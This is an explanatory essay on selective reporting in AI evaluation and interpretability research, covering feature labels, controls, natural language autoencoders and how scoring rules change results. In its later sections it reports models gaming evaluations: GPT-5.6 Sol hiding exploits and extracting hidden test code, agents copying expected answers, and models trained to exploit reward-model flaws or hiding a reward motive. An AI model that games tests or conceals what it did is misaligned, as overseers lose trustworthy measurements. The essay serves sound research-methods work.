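# Selective Reporting of Anomalous Outputs in AI Evaluation and Interpretability

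## Anomalous outputs and the claims they test

In research on AI systems, selective reporting means choosing which of a system's outputs to show based on how well they fit the proposed explanation, without telling the reader. An output is anything a run of the system produces that a report could show, such as a model's answer, the record of an agent working through a task, or an interpretability tool's reading of the model's inner workings. An interpretation is the report's claim about what those outputs show. An output is anomalous if the interpretation, as stated, makes it impossible or unlikely.

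Some selection is unavoidable because even a modest evaluation yields hundreds of long records, too many to print in a report. Selection becomes a problem when the omitted outputs are the ones that would have counted against the interpretation. Readers then can't tell the interpretation from a correct one, because it fits every output they see.

### Where the outputs come from

In an evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a task, let it run and score the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives fairly standard definitions. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. A grader, which UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) calls a scorer in its Inspect framework, scores the attempt. The transcript is the complete record of the run, including the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Agents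 behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with 40 hacking challenges and ten runs of each, giving 400 pass-or-fail results. A score omits most of the information in the transcript, and the transcript can mislead too. Anthropic points out that a flight-booking agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

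An interpretability study examines a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and answer. Researchers can record these numbers but cannot read them directly, so they need a tool to turn them into a readout of words, labels or scores. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary, and a common readout for one feature is the list of texts on which it is most active. A person or another model then describes what the texts have in common. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide this kind of work into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. They treat a description as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and they complain that the field has commonly confused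 hypotheses with validated descriptions. In one result they cite, which shows why validation matters, human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model, depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

### Three forms of claim

An output is anomalous only relative to a claim. An agent's deletion of a file is anomalous under the claim that it never deletes files, but not under the claim that it sometimes does. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on what makes one explanation of a neural network better than another, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write P(x|E) for the probability of the data x if the explanation E is true. In this notation, an output is anomalous if P(x|E) is zero or low. Any particular thousand-word transcript is very improbable under every explanation, so x should be the kind of output (the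 agent deleted a file), and its probability should preferably be compared with its probability under a rival explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define an explanation's precision as the expected value of log P(x|E) if E is true, which measures how tightly the explanation concentrates its predictions. A vague explanation spreads probability over so many outputs that hardly any can count as anomalous.

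Suppose a tool identifies a feature in a language model, and the twenty texts that activate it most are all lies, including a forged alibi, a phishing email and a con artist's patter. The researchers label it the deception feature. Someone then tests a wider range of text and finds that recipes for lentil soup also activate the feature fairly strongly. The significance of this finding depends on what the researchers claimed about the feature in their report.

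If the report claims only that the feature can fire on deceptive text, one verified case proves it. The recipes are not evidence against this claim, and neither are a hundred lies on which the feature did not fire, so the report can omit them without hiding anything relevant to it. The same applies to claims about what a model is able to do. An agent that breaks into a test server once is able to break into that server, whatever happened in the other nine runs. Failures are weak evidence against ability in any case. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on their hacking tasks and found runs in which the agent declined key steps as "too dangerous", which suggests unwillingness more than lack of skill. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes the related point that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would get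 the model through more tasks. If a report claims that a model never does something, one verified case is enough to refute it.

A "can" claim supports few conclusions, but someone who has just read twenty striking examples will probably conclude that the feature usually fires on lies. A report can imply that the outputs it shows are typical of the rest, which is a representativeness claim, without stating it. The recipes are relevant to that claim.

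Suppose the claim is instead that the text is deceptive 90 per cent of the time when the feature fires. A single recipe cannot refute this, since the claim allows for one exception in ten. Testing it requires counts, including the total number of outputs from which the report drew its examples. Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 passages in a large sample, of which 900 are deceptive, 60 are recipes and 40 are other harmless text. The claim is then correct. If the researchers drop the recipes as noise without saying so, the reported rate becomes 900 out of 940, or nearly 96 per cent, which is wrong even though every passage in the report is real. The sample might also contain 5,000 deceptive passages, in which case the feature fires on only 18 per cent of them. Neither the 90 per cent nor the 18 per cent can be calculated from the feature's twenty strongest examples.

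Anthropic describes two measures of an agent's success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent with a 75 per cent success rate has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.25³), but only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in all three (0.75³). With ten attempts, the figures are very nearly 100 per cent and about 6 per cent. One successful transcript under the heading "the agent books flights" supports the claim that the agent can book flights, but most people will read it as a claim that the agent does so reliably.

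The label "deception feature" suggests a stronger claim than either of these, that the component's function is to represent deception. A single robust counterexample can matter a great deal to this claim. To be robust, it should recur when someone repeats the measurement, should not result from a mislabelled text or a fault in the tool, and should be strong enough to affect what the model does. The lentil soup example looks like a good candidate.

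A defender of the label can still reply that the model may have misrepresented the soup as a swindle, in which case the feature does represent deception and the error is the model's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from earlier work by Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and the reply draws on the third. First, the activations must carry enough information about the property that researchers could train a classifier to detect it from them. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the relevant task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that if researchers insert it while the model processes an input that lacks the property, the model should become more likely to treat the input as having it.

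But that reply can be tested. If the model takes the recipe to be a trick, it should behave accordingly, for example by answering yes when asked whether the author is trying to deceive anyone. If it discusses simmering times instead, and suppressing the feature scrambles the order of the cooking steps, then the feature probably tracks something else, such as sequences of instructions, which con artists' scripts also contain, and the label is wrong or at best partial. Even then, the tool or another background assumption could be partly at fault, which is a general difficulty in refuting any hypothesis.

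### Selective reporting and its neighbours

The researchers who found the recipes could keep them out of the report in several ways, and not all of them are selective reporting.

An exclusion is disclosed when the report states both the rule for leaving outputs out and the number removed. Dubois and colleagues write that they filtered out empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, and they print the line of code that selects the complete ones. They report that 1,247 transcripts remained, but not how many they removed. Nothing suggests that the missing runs would have changed anything in their paper, which is a methods guide. Still, incomplete runs may not be a random sample, since an agent that gets stuck or crashes its environment may leave one behind, and without the count readers can't work out how much the missing runs could change a rate.

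Picking an example because it is short and legible is harmless as long as the surrounding text presents it only as an illustration. Deliberate selection can even be good practice. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to oversample rare but important categories, and to read successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because those may hide an unintended shortcut. But an output often seems unclear because the interpretation fits it badly, so a researcher who discards unclear examples may also discard the anomalous ones.

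Fabrication means reporting an output that no run produced, or altering one that a run did produce. Selective reporting presents only genuine outputs but misleads by omitting others. Checking that each quoted transcript exists will therefore catch fabrication but miss selective reporting.

Intent plays no part in the definition. Choosing by fit does not require a wish to deceive: a researcher may take the recipes for a bug and delete them in good faith. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who read meanings off strongly activating examples may project their own understanding onto a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. Software can do the choosing as well. If a tool displays the twenty strongest examples and someone writes the label from those twenty, the display will fit the label by construction. The evidence suffers equally in all these cases, and a report seldom gives anyone the means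 to establish a motive. (An inquiry into misconduct would need one, but it would be answering a different question.)

An undisclosed filter might drop outputs for a reason unrelated to fit, such as length, and still remove mostly anomalous ones. This falls strictly outside the definition, but it does the same damage, so a judge should likewise ask for the filtering rule and the number of outputs it removed.

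### Writing down what the interpretation rules out

An anomalous output can test an interpretation only if the interpretation rules something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this a requirement in *A Mathematical Philosophy*, which defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and sampling methods. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions, even ones that predict just as well. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps, so a correlation is not enough. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. On their definition, an explanation that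 fails any of the four criteria is not a valid mechanistic explanation, however plausible it sounds.

This is one of several proposals. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" to causal mechanisms, and describe an even narrower usage that requires a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues apply the word to work on the mechanisms behind neural networks' ability to generalise. Most evaluation reports make no mechanistic claim, so they fall outside all of these definitions. Their claims about behaviour must still rule out some possible outputs before any output can test them.

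Falsifiability is a fairly low bar, though. After finding the recipes, the researchers could amend their label to "deception and cookery", and after the next surprise to "deception, cookery and chess openings". Each version is falsifiable and fits everything seen up to that point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a requirement from David Deutsch, that a good explanation be hard to vary. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of log P(x|E) − k(E), where x is the data that researchers fitted the explanation to and k measures the explanation's complexity. Adding cookery to the label makes it somewhat more accurate on the recipes but also more complex. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would prefer "step-by-step instructions" to the original label if it accounted for the lies and the recipes equally well, was no more complex, and better predicted new text. They rate sparse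 autoencoders as only middling on this criterion, partly because researchers tend to enlarge the dictionary of features without clear justification.

It is easiest to patch an interpretation after seeing the outputs. A sympathetic reader who sees an output about soup may recall that some recipes hide spinach from children, and conclude that cookery is a kind of deception. The first task in judging a report is therefore to write down which outputs the interpretation rules out, before looking at more of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, which is its success on the data behind it, from its fruitfulness, which is its success on data that nobody had when it was made. The outputs printed in a report mostly bear on accuracy, and it can be hard to tell how much the explanation was changed to fit them. Sharkey and colleagues note that interpretability researchers commonly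 describe and test a circuit over several rounds, and that papers rarely show more than the final description.

For the deception feature, the list might include the predictions that the feature stays below a tenth of its highest activation on recipes, bus timetables and weather reports, and that suppressing it leaves the model's cooking instructions unchanged. Whether a recipe with hidden spinach counts as deception needs to be decided in advance. For the 90 per cent claim, one would expect about 100 harmless passages in a random sample of 1,000 firings, and more than 130 would be over three standard deviations too many. For the bare "can" claim, the list contains little more than the requirement that the one case shown is what it seems to be. Sometimes the list for a much grander claim is just as short, which is useful to know before searching the logs.

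Researchers need to read some transcripts before they can draw up such a list. Dubois and colleagues put reading transcripts by hand before refining the research question. That order makes sense because their own keyword search for refusals missed the ones that models had phrased in other words. Researchers can write the list after the first reading, as long as they do so before the next one.

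## Finding where outputs drop out of interpretability reports

A reader who has listed the outputs an interpretation rules out also needs to know where such outputs could have been left out of the report. This can happen at many points, because interpretability tools produce far more readings than anyone can examine. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Suppose the researchers behind the deception feature trained a dictionary of 10,000 features at each of 40 layers, then ran the model on 200 prompts of 300 tokens each. That gives 400,000 features and 60,000 tokens, or 24 billion readings, of which their figure shows twenty.

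### From the tool to the figure

The largest share of outputs drops out when researchers choose which component to write about. For example, they may search for features that respond to lies, look through 50 candidates and report only the cleanest. This is a sensible way to find an interesting feature, but it reveals little about what features are usually like. A reader should ask how many components the researchers inspected, why they chose this one, and what a few drawn at random from the same dictionary look like.

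The choice of layer can matter just as much. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The researchers tried it on a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. At a layer just before the model's midpoint, the descriptions mentioned reward models. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they did not, although they often mentioned the model's individual quirks. The researchers had a reason to prefer the earlier layer, since previous work had located a related feature there, but they report both results. If they had left out the later layer, readers might think the tool finds the hidden motive at any layer. Readers of similar reports can ask for the result at every layer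 tried, or for evidence that the researchers fixed the layer beforehand.

The choice of prompt raises the same problem. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They add that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. When a result rests on one prompt, readers should ask how many other prompts the researchers tried and what happened when they reworded the original.

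Someone then chooses which inputs to display. The deception label was based on the twenty texts with the highest activations, which left out the lentil soup recipe because its activation was lower. Readers should ask for texts from the whole range of activation, including some on which the feature does not fire. If recipes account for 6 per cent of firings, a random sample of twenty firings has about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one recipe.

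Some tools, such as the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens, return a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by converting an intermediate activation into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The top of the list for a phishing email might include "fraud", "the", "trick", "ing", "simmer" and some punctuation. Removing "the", "ing" and the punctuation makes the list readable. Researchers who do this by eye will probably remove "simmer" too, because it looks like noise to anyone who thinks the subject is deception. Readers need the raw list with its ranks, and a filtering rule that a script could apply without using the interpretation.

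When an interpretability tool describes activations in a paragraph of prose, researchers usually quote only part of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which they rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the conflict. The interpretability tool's descriptions included references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An excerpt that included the word "deception" but not its position would support the conclusion that the model had planned to deceive. To judge an excerpt, readers need the full description, its position and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They also need several descriptions of the same activation, because the tool samples its wording at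 random.

### A hundred attractive examples by chance

Suppose that 1 per cent of units look meaningful by chance, because their top examples happen to share a theme. A layer of 10,000 units would then contain about 100 that look meaningful, even if none of the units represents anything. A paper that shows six examples could have drawn them all from these 100, or from about 4,000 across all 40 layers.

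Even when somewhat more units look meaningful than chance predicts, many of them may be flukes. If chance predicts 100 and 130 look meaningful, the excess is about three standard deviations (assuming the units are independent), so some of the 130 are probably real. But roughly three-quarters of them would still be flukes, and a reader looking at one unit can't tell whether it is a fluke.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a 5 per cent threshold becomes 0.0005 per cent for 10,000 units. Applying the correction requires knowing how many units the researchers examined, and a report of successes alone does not include that number.

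A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out some task, such as detecting curves in an image. The standard criticism of circuit research is that researchers have picked neurons whose connections looked suggestive and told a story about them, without correcting for all the other groups they could have picked. Critics make a similar complaint about feature visualisation, which synthesises images that strongly excite a neuron. They say the images in a well-known paper are much clearer than those for neurons chosen at random. The objection also applies to tasks, since papers seldom explain why they study one toy task and not another, and some results may owe their success to that choice.

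The circuits may still be real. The same criticism describes the published accounts as good hypotheses, and says that some of the work, including the detailed study of curve detectors, leaves little room for plausible doubt. The objection is to using selected examples in place of a rigorous test. Another concern is that a field that rewards its best-looking examples will tend to develop methods that do well in the best case, while safety work depends on the average and worst cases.

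### Controls with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found spots in the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The test is to run the full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and see whether the analysis still returns an explanation.

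Interpretability methods often produce plausible results on networks that have learned nothing. The paper's minimal example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicts the sentiment with some success. The paper cites similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders that found apparently interpretable features in random networks.

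A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the stray correlations. It does not help when an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network, so the paper proposes comparing the two networks directly. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B randomised versions of it, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

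With only 20 randomised versions, p can already be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the raw embeddings, which represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. The claim that the layers build up a representation of space therefore still holds, but much of the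 information a reader might have credited to them was already in the embeddings.

The control accounts for selective reporting only if the researchers repeat the selection on the random networks. If they present the best of 10,000 features from the trained network, they should compare it with the best of 10,000 from each random network.

Even that doesn't solve a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as more fundamental, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. This can happen, for example, when either of two pathways is enough to produce the behaviour. A report that gives only one explanation omits the others, which the researchers may never have seen. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, and a reader can at least ask whether a second search with a different random seed found the same circuit.

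### The case for studying selected examples

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn defend close study of individual cases. They argue that significance tests suit a mature field, where researchers have a short list of hypotheses and know what to measure. In interpretability, they say, it is still debatable whether "features" are a sensible unit of analysis. They add that a single number hides most of what is going on, and measuring it rigorously is no use if it doesn't track the property of interest. In an example from their own team's work, summary statistics made a new method of training feature dictionaries look promising until someone inspected the features.

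They are convinced by a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope would still have been real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out of his book.

This seems right about discovery, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its requirements. But a signal of structure shows only that something is there, not what it is or how common it is, and most interpretability reports make claims about at least one of those.

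The argument also depends on ruling out other sources of the structure. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision. Some look highly structured mainly because the original image is. The deception feature may have the same weakness. Its top twenty texts are strikingly alike, but the corpus already contained many similar texts, and sorting by anything that correlates with topic could have brought them together. When a tool describes activations in prose, a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not the description is correct.

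Selected examples are less misleading when researchers report how many attempts they were chosen from. In 2025, researchers introduced attribution graphs, which estimate how much each of a model's features contributed to a particular answer. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the examples they highlighted were success cases. Readers can therefore take the examples as evidence of what the method can do, and expect it to give no satisfying insight on about three-quarters of similar prompts. The figure is rough because the researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and it doesn't measure how often a satisfying explanation is correct.

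### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, the natural language autoencoder, shows how hard it can be to judge an excerpt. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for keeping the difference small, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

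FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average).

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to infer what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. This training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

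They present the tool through case studies, using "curated excerpts" with their own emphasis, and support these with other evidence. For example, when Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. In another case study, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and got the new rhyme about half the time. They print some of the garbled failures.

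Still, an excerpt gives little idea of what else the description contained. The researchers had a smaller model extract checkable claims about the input text and judge whether each was true. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repetition. This is reasonable for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. But the measurements do not cover claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones people most want to quote.

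To find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, they counted transcripts instead of quoting excerpts. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This rule magnifies small errors. If 1 per cent of descriptions mentioned evaluations by mistake, it would flag about 40 per cent of transcripts. Controls are therefore essential, and here the tool flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The paper also reports that the tool fell short on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the model expressed suspicion in more transcripts than the tool flagged.

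Other researchers have since examined how much depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained one autoencoder on normal summaries and another on summaries Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the normal autoencoder explained 70 per cent of the variance and the false-start one explained 68 per cent. Yet 99.3 per cent of the false-start autoencoder's statements were implausible, meaning they misdescribed the text the model was reading. Few of the normal autoencoder's statements were plausible either, and their share fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. One possible explanation for the similar variance figures is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, which may carry most of the information the reconstructor needs.

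This was a single small model trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder does considerably better. Its statements are plausible about 64 per cent of the time on themes, 28 per cent on named entities and 24 per cent on details. But its reconstruction score, 0.61, is lower than either Qwen autoencoder's, so a high score is poor evidence that a quoted sentence is true.

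### Good readouts with no net benefit

A report can fill its figures with readouts that are both correct and useful. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the tools help when misleading readouts are counted too. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

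The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. An AI agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

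The results below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the agent gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
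| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse.

Individual readouts could still be impressive. In an earlier run, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. The agent raised its probability for the claim from 0.25 to 0.72, and the claim was true. In another case, Gemma had filled in a Twitch streamer's name, "xqc", by copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It lowered its probability for the claim from 0.56 to 0.32, but this claim was also true. Readers of a paper that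 reported only the decompiler case would overestimate the tool, even though the paper would contain no false statement.

Karvonen and colleagues also had a judge, which did not know the right answers, search the autoencoder's descriptions for anything that supported the proposed cause. It found support for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. A supporting excerpt is thus only about 1.6 times as likely when the proposed cause is real, and someone looking for one to support a wrong explanation will find it nearly a third of the time. Explicit statements that one thing caused another appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims.

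The study excluded most of its claims but was open about doing so. Of 4,433 claims about Gemma, 1,637 remained after the researchers removed vague mechanisms and balanced true claims with false ones. They then removed edits whose effects did not reproduce, which left 1,433, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294. They released the unfiltered claims and the filter code. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered set either. The researchers also provide 20 randomly chosen investigations alongside four hand-picked ones.

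Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, so the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. They have done better on models with deliberately implanted quirks. In the test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders helped agents uncover the hidden motive. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues add that investigators often concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readouts, which may contain more information than the average one. This is a fair argument for selection, but testing it requires a comparison with what people could have learned without the tool. They note that most case studies in system cards, the safety documents Anthropic publishes with its models, lack this comparison.

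The CHIVE paper makes such a comparison for four case studies of natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without any readout, and asked for likely causes. For every case study, the published cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

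## Finding where outputs drop out of evaluation reports

Evaluation reports often give a single success rate that seems to cover every run, whereas readers of an interpretability report know they are seeing only a few readings out of billions. The success rate depends on which runs evaluators count and how they classify them, and these decisions can change it by more than the difference between two models.

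Suppose evaluators launch 400 runs of a coding agent. In 40 runs the agent crashes or runs out of time, in 20 it refuses the task, and in 60 it passes the tests by cheating, for example by copying the expected answers from a hidden file. The other 280 are ordinary attempts, of which 140 succeed. If the evaluators keep all 400 runs and treat cheating as failure, the success rate is 35 per cent. If they drop the crashes, the refusals and the cheating, it is 50 per cent. If they drop only the crashes and refusals and count the cheating as success, it is 59 per cent (200 out of 340). A reader who sees only the last figure can't work out the other two.

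### From launch to headline number

A crashed run should count if the agent caused the crash. If the agent filled the disk, or repeated the same command until its time ran out, the run belongs in the results. If the data centre lost power, evaluators can drop the run and launch another. Time limits affect long tasks most. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs on a hard task and times out in 60, dropping the timeouts raises its success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. On an easy task with five timeouts, the same rule hardly matters. Readers therefore need the number of runs launched and completed for each task, with the reasons for the difference.

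Replacing runs can also distort the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 75 per cent of the time if the evaluators rerun every failure once and record the better result. The published table doesn't show whether they reran every failure or only the runs interrupted by power cuts.

Refusals are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on the claim. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, and they use two rules for refusals. When the test is whether a model will produce something dangerous or abusive, a refusal is the desired behaviour, so they include it in the total used to calculate the rate. When the test is whether the model's answer matches a known fact, a refusal contains no answer to check, so they exclude it. They also report the refusal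 rate separately. If a model refuses 50 of 100 dangerous requests and answers 10 of the others harmfully, the harmful rate is 10 per cent with refusals included in the total and 20 per cent without them.

Scores also become hard to compare when one model gets more attempts than another. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to make a model's results look better than they are, nearly all of them short of outright fraud. In one example, Google launched Gemini by comparing its majority vote over 32 answers to each school maths problem with a GPT-4 Turbo score from ordinary step-by-step prompting. In another, choosing the best of 10,000 random seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82 per cent on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. The list is useful as a historical catalogue, but Leech and colleagues don't estimate how common the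 practices were, and many of their examples involve models that are long out of date.

### Runs in which the model cheated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the treatment of cheating changed the model's 50% time horizon by a factor of more than 20. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

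Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model completes each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which it crosses 50 per cent. For a strong model, which completes nearly all the short tasks, this estimate depends mostly on the few long ones.

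METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

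| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put it far ahead of both.

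Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest. That seems unlikely if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because discarding would then remove mainly runs that would have failed. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A report that gave only the 71-hour figure would hide how little data supported it.

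All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The 11.3-hour figure is the result of METR's usual rule and shouldn't be quoted alone as its best estimate.

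This is a good example of disclosure because METR states its definition of cheating, its usual rule, two alternatives, and how each affects the result. Readers can see that the conclusion depends on the rule, although they would need the results of individual runs to try a fourth rule.

METR also discloses that results could have dropped out after the analysis. METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information, and that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

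### Incoherent answers

The definition of what researchers are measuring can also include a filter. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after further training only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. To measure it, they used a second model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Following their work, Domingues and colleagues treat an answer as coherent if it scores above 50 for coherence and as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment. Many later papers use the same thresholds.

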